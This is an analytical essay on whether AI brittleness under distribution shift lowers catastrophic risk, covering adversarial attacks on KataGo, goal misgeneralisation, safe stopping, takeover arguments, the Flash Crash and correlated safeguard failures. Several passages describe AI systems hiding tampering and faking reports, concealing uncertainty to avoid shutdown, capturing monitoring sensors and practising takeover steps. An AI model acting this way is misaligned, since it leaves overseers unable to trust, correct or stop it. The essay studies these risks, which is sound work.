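KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their first attack tricked KataGo into ending games early when it played without searching ahead. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this and repeated the training, their program found a completely different weakness.

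In the second attack, the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around another group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to avoid capture. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Looking further ahead helped somewhat, but KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move. Human experts can carry out the same attack, though the adversary itself loses to amateurs.

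KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the second defence, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table shows how often new attackers won. One figure for the December 2023 network comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The defender plays better when it examines more positions per move.

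| Defender | Attack | Positions per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trick involving a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
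| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The specially trained defenders did nearly always beat the attacks they had practised against, and one attack's win rate fell to 4% when the defender looked further ahead. But new attacks still took much less computing power than the defence. The attacker that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, and the last attacker from the nine rounds used 26%.

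### Why skill did not bring robustness

A program that trains against itself gets good at the positions that tend to arise in those games. It never has to face an opponent who plays badly in general but knows one of its weaknesses. KataGo is strong on average in games like those it practised, but an attacker needs only one kind of position where it fails. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since the transformer, which also learned by self-play, had it too. They don't rule out that a much deeper network would avoid it.

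KataGo also learned slowly from its defeats. After training on many ring positions, it still lost to rings of a different size or with a different arrangement of stones inside. These differences hardly matter to people, and a good player can easily explain the defence to a beginner. So KataGo was superhuman at Go but much less sample-efficient than an amateur at learning this one defence, which is roughly the combination premise 4 requires.

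The contest was uneven, however, because in each final test the attacker kept learning while the defender's network stayed fixed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender that also kept learning during the contest might do better. Their attackers also had to play many games against the defender. One attacker needed about 500 days of computing on a single graphics card to win 60% of games at a modest search setting. People trying to stop a hostile AI system could practise like this only if they had a copy of it, though the company that built it probably would have one.

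The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and nobody appears to have published a similar attack on a later one. Language-model agents have a defence that KataGo lacks, because they can read an explanation of a trick and keep it in their notes. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that recent models can make good use of such information in simple settings. But none of those games has an opponent who studies the player, so the results don't show that newer systems would resist such an opponent.

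A newer defense doesn't remove the attacker's advantage in computer security. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports that when AI agents took turns attacking and repairing software, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code.

An AI system doesn't have to keep up with every change it causes, as long as it adapts faster than the people trying to stop it. People who defend premise 4 usually assume that the AI system is the side that cannot keep up. A system with fixed weights and poor memory might well be, if its opponents had time to study it. But laws, hospitals and power grids also change slowly, and an AI system that learned quickly could probe them for weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues' program probed KataGo.

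## Whether brittle systems make catastrophe less likely

Premise 5 holds that if an AI system falls behind the changes it causes, its failure would reduce the harm. That depends on what the system does once its training no longer fits its surroundings. It may stop safely, for instance by handing control to a person. It may fail harmfully, by carrying on and making bad decisions. It may also keep its skills but pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

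An AI system might run a city's water supply so well that new factories move in and demand no longer resembles anything in its training data. It could then stop safely, raising an alarm and leaving the valves to the engineers, or it could fail harmfully by misjudging demand and draining the reservoir that supplies the hospitals. Goal misgeneralisation is a third possibility. If fewer complaints always meant better water during training, the system might now keep complaints low by sending the clean water to the districts that complain most.

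Only the safe stop clearly supports premise 5. A harmful failure supports it only if the system was carrying out a hostile plan, but even then, a failed attack can kill people. Goal misgeneralisation doesn't fit premise 3, because the system is still good at achieving the goal it pursues.

### Skills that outlast the intended goal

Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) produced goal misgeneralisation in agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

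Training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go right" equally, so it gave the agents no information about which one the designers meant. When the researchers also placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, the agents made this mistake less often. The shift was small and caused by the researchers, so the experiment gives no evidence about how often self-induced shift has this effect. But it shows that a change in surroundings can make an agent's behaviour wrong while leaving its skills intact.

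More skill would not solve the problem. A robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter may later find a vase in the way. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or irrelevant. The robot has to ask someone, or leave the vase alone until it knows.

### What a safe stop requires

A system can stop in time only if it detects that something is wrong. Tu Trinh and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun and a maze game, with agents that could ask a mentor for help. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did poorly. A simple rule of asking for help after a long time on an unsolved level did better. That rule relies on a visible lack of progress, which would be missing in the water system because a low number of complaints looks like success.

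The system must also be inclined to stop. Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) found that language-model agents tend by default to keep acting even when there are signs of danger. Developers can make stopping more likely by changing the agents' instructions. When the researchers added a note saying that the agents could quit, and should do so if they could not rule out bad consequences, safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

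Someone then has to take over, or the system needs a harmless fallback. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) proved that an agent can avoid irreversible errors by asking a mentor, and that it needs to ask less and less often as it learns. But the mentor has to know what to do. In a world that AI systems had transformed, there might be no such person, as with DAgger's expert. Doing nothing is a reasonable fallback for the coffee robot, but not for an aircraft in flight.

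A system that meets all these requirements recognises the limits of its training and acts sensibly on that knowledge, so it is less brittle than one that carries on. Brittleness therefore doesn't produce safe stopping, and developers have to build it. Safe stopping is also least likely in hostile systems, where the argument most depends on it. A hostile system would have a reason to hide its uncertainty and not ask for help, since the person who answered might switch it off.

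### Why a takeover might be too hard

The strongest argument for premise 5 concerns hostile systems that fail unintentionally. Nobody can train a system on real takeovers of the world. An attempt would probably take many steps, each of which could change the situation for the next, while people tried to stop it. A brittle system might complete several steps and then make a mistake that exposed it.

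The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a related argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They distinguish short-term work, such as a program or a bridge design, which people can judge on its merits, from long-term strategy, which nobody can judge with confidence until its results are known. They expect AI to be much better than people at short-term work. But large systems of interacting people are chaotic, they argue, so small errors in a forecast grow quickly. Beyond some horizon, even a very capable planner predicts no better than someone using a simple rule.

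In a hypothetical forecast whose errors double every month, an initial error of 1% reaches 100% after about six and a half months. Making the initial information 1,000 times more accurate gives a planner only about ten more months. That is a small gain for such a large improvement, although ten months of extra foresight could still be decisive in a conflict.

Barak and Edelman therefore think that people with short-term AI tools could compete with an AI system that makes its own long-term plans. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They cite test scores from the Swedish army as evidence that intelligence matters less for strategy. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for Swedish men. Doctors averaged about 1.2 but earned a third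 as much.

Chaos is a separate obstacle from brittleness, because it would limit even a system that coped perfectly with distribution shift. It also limits the people defending against that system. The two obstacles may add up, because a takeover attempt would provoke many people to react at once, presumably making events both less familiar and less predictable.

### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also expects AI to have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks, and he doubts stories in which an AI outwits humanity with an incomprehensibly clever plan. But he considered the comparison of professions the weakest part of the essay. He argued that chief executives are still quite intelligent, that experience matters a lot to their performance, and that companies choose them imperfectly. He added that their high pay could suggest that their abilities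 make a large difference.

Christiano's main objection is that an AI system could acquire long-term goals even if its developers wanted only short-term work. Suppose a company trains a programming system by running its code and checking the logs and users' reactions in the first hour. Training then rewards good code, but also code that hides errors or fakes user reports. Weeks later, the company discovers some of this tampering and trains the system against it. The system may learn not to tamper with the evidence, or it may learn not to tamper in any way the company would eventually discover. The second requires it to care about what happens weeks or months later. Each time the company looks further ahead for problems, it may extend the system's horizon too. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the methods of that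 time.

An ordinary ability to plan could be enough for such a system if it were exceptionally skilled at short tasks, such as breaking into computers. Christiano also doubted that people could rely on AI tools for protection, because if the training problem were widespread, the tools might have it too and turn against people.

In the same discussion, a defender of the essay answered that companies have their own reasons to deal with a deceptive system, much as they would with a dishonest employee. The tampering would have to be almost perfectly hidden for managers to believe that it wasn't costing them money. This seems right for frequent, clumsy tampering, but it is less reassuring about a system that behaves well until it has a chance to do something nobody could reverse.

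### Early failures and repair

Brittleness could also reduce risk by letting developers learn from early failures. A brittle system is likely to fail often, in small ways, long before anyone builds one that could cause a catastrophe.

In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed four optimists: Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, the machine-learning researcher Adam Gleave and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who later summarised the conversations. They expected AI to improve fairly gradually, and most of them thought that machine-learning researchers would work on safety problems once the evidence for them was clearer. Shah put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without extra work by people who focus on the long-term future. He guessed that the chance of doom would be 70% if AI suddenly became far more capable.

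These estimates are seven years old and predate most of the systems in this debate. The mechanism behind them still seems sound in some cases. For example, OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users within days of releasing it.

Shah named a likely source of disagreement, which is whether developers would really solve the problems or apply a "bandaid fix that doesn't scale". KataGo's training against ring attacks was a narrow fix of this kind, because it left KataGo vulnerable to new versions of the attack. So was the filter that stopped a booking chatbot from lying but not from manipulating users.

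An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose hostile systems attempt a takeover one after another, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If each failure has a 50% chance of leading people to a permanent solution, the chance that some attempt eventually succeeds is

0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 9.5%

If only one failure in ten leads to a permanent solution, the figure is about 34%. The systems are equally brittle in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how people respond to the warnings.

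Good repairs also reduce the benefit of brittleness, because if developers fix whatever made a system fail, the next system is less likely to fail for that reason. The failures are useful as warnings only if people use the time they gain to make systems safer as well as more reliable.

### When mistakes become too expensive to learn from

In a conversation with Ronny Fernandez about AI risk, the AI forecaster Ege Erdil pointed out that learning from failure works as long as failures do little harm. If a program that generates pictures of faces produces one bad picture in a million, nobody suffers much, and the developer can use the mistake to improve the program. But if one mistake could end civilisation, developers can't wait for it to happen and then retrain the system.

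Fernandez replied that he would be much less worried if catastrophic mistakes were that rare, because he had been imagining that most superintelligent systems would aim at something terrible. Erdil answered that people would run many such systems and use them for many decisions. If each decision independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million decisions would be 63%.

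The same limit applies to an AI system that wants to take control. It can't practise the complete takeover, and a failed attempt might get it switched off or retrained. So at the step where it most needs experience, it has to rely on skills it learned elsewhere. This is one of the better reasons to think premise 4 might hold, even for a system that learns quickly from minor mistakes.

But the system and its developers don't face the same limit. An AI system can practise many parts of a takeover during ordinary work, such as writing persuasive messages and finding weaknesses in software. A failed break-in may look like a bug. If developers catch one system, others may try later, but people might not get another chance after losing control.

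Brittleness reduces the risk of catastrophe most when the system is unaware of it, which developers can't count on. A brittle system that overestimates itself may act too soon and give people a warning. One that knows its limits may wait, behave well and use the time to learn.

### Harm before the shift, or without much of it

All of this assumes, as premises 1 and 2 state, that a dangerous system would change the world greatly and face conditions unlike its training data. An engineered pathogen could cause a catastrophe before either happened.

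A capable system might also choose steps that change little, so great change may be partly avoidable, contrary to premise 1. If the system knows that it works well with today's software, laws and companies, it has a reason to leave them in place while it gains influence. It could win contracts, manage accounts and gain access to more computers, all of which would look like normal business. Agents have already stayed competent over long runs of fairly ordinary work. Self-induced shift would still constrain such a system, because avoiding disruption rules out some of the faster or more powerful plans, and the system can't stop people and other systems from changing things.

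Great change could also leave humans unable to oversee the AI before it disables the AI itself. In Christiano's 2021 story, automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and AI systems manage companies, audits and defence. The systems keep working because they keep training on new results. Gradually, people can no longer tell whether a factory is making household goods or weapons without asking another AI system. People add cameras and audits, but other AI systems build and maintain them. Eventually the systems take over the sensors and make every report look perfect.

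This story points to a gap in the hopeful argument, though it is fiction and Christiano did not present it as his most likely future, so it is not evidence about probabilities. The gap is that premise 2 covers only whether the AI system meets conditions unlike its training data. People also learned to supervise companies and armies before AI changed the world, and they may adapt more slowly than systems that retrain every week.

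### When the breakdown is the catastrophe

For systems that society depends on, the opposite of premise 5 may be true. In 2019 Christiano described a future in which people fix the small failures of automation and therefore rely on it increasingly. Eventually, society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack creates conditions that none of these systems was trained for. One failure sets off others, and people must keep relying on systems that no longer behave as intended.

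In Christiano's version, some of the systems also seek influence and gain more from the collapse than from continuing to cooperate. People who discussed his essay disagreed about this. One objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose, and compared the idea to every world leader launching a coup at once. Another replied that something similar happened in China in the early 20th century, when many military commanders became warlords without any strong agreement among them. But brittle systems that depend on each other are enough to cause the cascade, even if none of them are hostile.

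### The Flash Crash of 2010

A small cascade of this kind happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, a day when markets were already falling. According to a report by two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, it began when an investment company used a program to sell futures contracts that track a broad index of share prices.

| Time | Event |
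|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The contracts lose about 3% of their value as high-speed traders and others also sell |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the price soon starts to recover |
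| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at least 60% away from recent prices |

The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High volume normally means many buyers. But high-speed traders bought contracts from the program and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. If each contract it sold had changed hands more than about 11 times within a minute, its own sales would have been enough to keep it speeding up, since 11.1 × 9% is about 100%. This is self-induced shift because the program's selling changed the relationship between volume, its main input, and the number of buyers.

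The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The same company's earlier sale of similar size, made by human traders and several programs that accounted for price and time, took more than five hours.

The crash also shows why a stop that is safe for one system may not be safe for the market. Many trading firms had systems that paused automatically when prices moved sharply. The pauses protected the firms but left hardly any buyers for some shares, which briefly traded for a cent. The exchange's pause worked better because it stopped everyone at once and gave buyers time to return.

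Most prices had recovered by 3 pm, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. No one can cancel the harm done when a hospital loses power or a city runs out of water. The episode is therefore good evidence that automated systems can drive each other into a harmful failure within minutes, but weak evidence that such a failure would reach the scale of a civilisation. The programs were also much simpler than modern AI, and people still dispute the cause. The exchange's operator argued that the sale was too small a share of trading to explain the crash, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to fraud involving fake orders that day.

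### Shared models and shared weaknesses

In the Flash Crash, different programs reacted to one another. Systems that share a model can also fail together without interacting, because a situation that makes one copy fail is likely to make the others fail.

Suppose ten regions each use an AI system to run their power grid, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The country can cope with two failures at once but not three. If the failures are independent, the chance of three or more is about 0.01%. If all ten regions use the same model and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the chance is 1%, almost 90 times as high.

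The same kind of correlation helped in the earlier example of 100 dangerous systems, because people needed every system to fail. It does harm when people need some systems to keep working. If companies use the same few models for most purposes, both effects could occur in the same world.

Shared software has already caused widespread failures without any AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Most organisations recovered within days because their staff could still repair the machines by hand. Recovery would be harder if AI systems had taken over the repair work and failed as well.

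The same problem affects safety measures. Developers increasingly combine several protections so that one can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that how well this works depends on how strongly the protections' failures are correlated. If three protections each miss 10% of dangerous actions independently, only 0.1% get past all three. If they all miss the same actions, 10% still get through. An unfamiliar situation could cause the protections to miss the same actions if, for example, a company used copies of one model to do the work, monitor it and investigate alarms.

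### Damage that accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, uses a thought experiment set in 2040 to illustrate how a breakdown could happen gradually. AI systems spread personalised propaganda, criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, and surveillance and economic disruption weaken trust in institutions. Each problem makes the others harder to manage, and society recovers only partly between crises until it collapses.

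Brittleness can contribute to some of the harm in this scenario. If one system's error becomes another system's input, later systems may build on it and make it worse, and the result may return to the first system as new data. But much of the harm comes from AI that works well for criminals, governments or propagandists, and making those systems more brittle could reduce it. The paper gives no probabilities, so it supports accumulation as a possible route to catastrophe, not a likely one. Better evidence would show whether societies recover fully after each disruption or are less able to cope with the next.

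The hopeful argument starts from the idea that an AI system can't control all the effects of its actions. In *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, Remmelt Ellen starts from the same idea but makes a more sweeping claim, that this lack of control makes advanced AI more dangerous. Ellen, who credits the reasoning to the systems thinker Forrest Landry, argues that a system can measure, predict and correct only a tiny share of its effects on the world. Some of the rest will happen to help machines survive and multiply, and those will tend to persist, whether or not any system intended them. Machines tolerate or need conditions that people don't, such as extreme temperatures, toxic chemicals and very little oxygen. Over time, machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves would therefore make the planet unfit for humans.

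This reverses premise 5. In the hopeful argument, uncontrolled side effects ruin the AI, but Ellen argues that selection favours the side effects that suit it. The main objection in the discussion was that Ellen's argument shows at most a practical difficulty, not a logical impossibility. The objector pointed out that societies can resist a temptation for generations, as most Hindus in India have done by not eating cows. Ellen answered that practical impossibility would be enough reason to restrict AI development.

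The objection is strong. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees while controlling almost nothing else that happens there, so it may be enough for a system to control a tiny share of its effects, if that is the share that matters. The argument also applies only to machinery that needs no people to maintain or reproduce it, which does not yet exist. But the argument is a useful reminder that we can't tell whom a system's side effects will harm just from knowing that the system can't control them.

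### Adding the two risks

Brittleness can make a takeover less likely and a breakdown more likely. Its overall effect depends on how large each risk was to begin with, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| | Takeover | Breakdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, robust systems | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| World A, brittle systems | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| World B, robust systems | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
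| World B, brittle systems | 0.1% | 3% | 3.1% |

The totals assume that the two catastrophes can't both happen. In both worlds, brittleness cuts the risk of takeover by 90%. In world A this removes nine percentage points of risk, far more than the breakdowns add. In world B the risk of takeover was only 1%, so brittleness can remove at most one percentage point, and the extra breakdowns add more than that.

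The comparison also depends on how bad each outcome is. People might rebuild after a breakdown, whereas a takeover could be permanent. In world B, brittleness does more good than harm if a breakdown is less than about 36% as bad as a takeover.

So someone who thinks takeover is likely has more reason to welcome brittleness than someone who thinks it is unlikely. Two people can therefore accept the same evidence about how AI systems fail but disagree about whether it is good news.

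People can also change the risk of breakdown without changing the AI systems. A city can keep engineers who know how to run the water supply by hand, and power companies can choose models from different suppliers. These precautions cost money every year, and they will look less necessary the longer the systems run without a serious failure.
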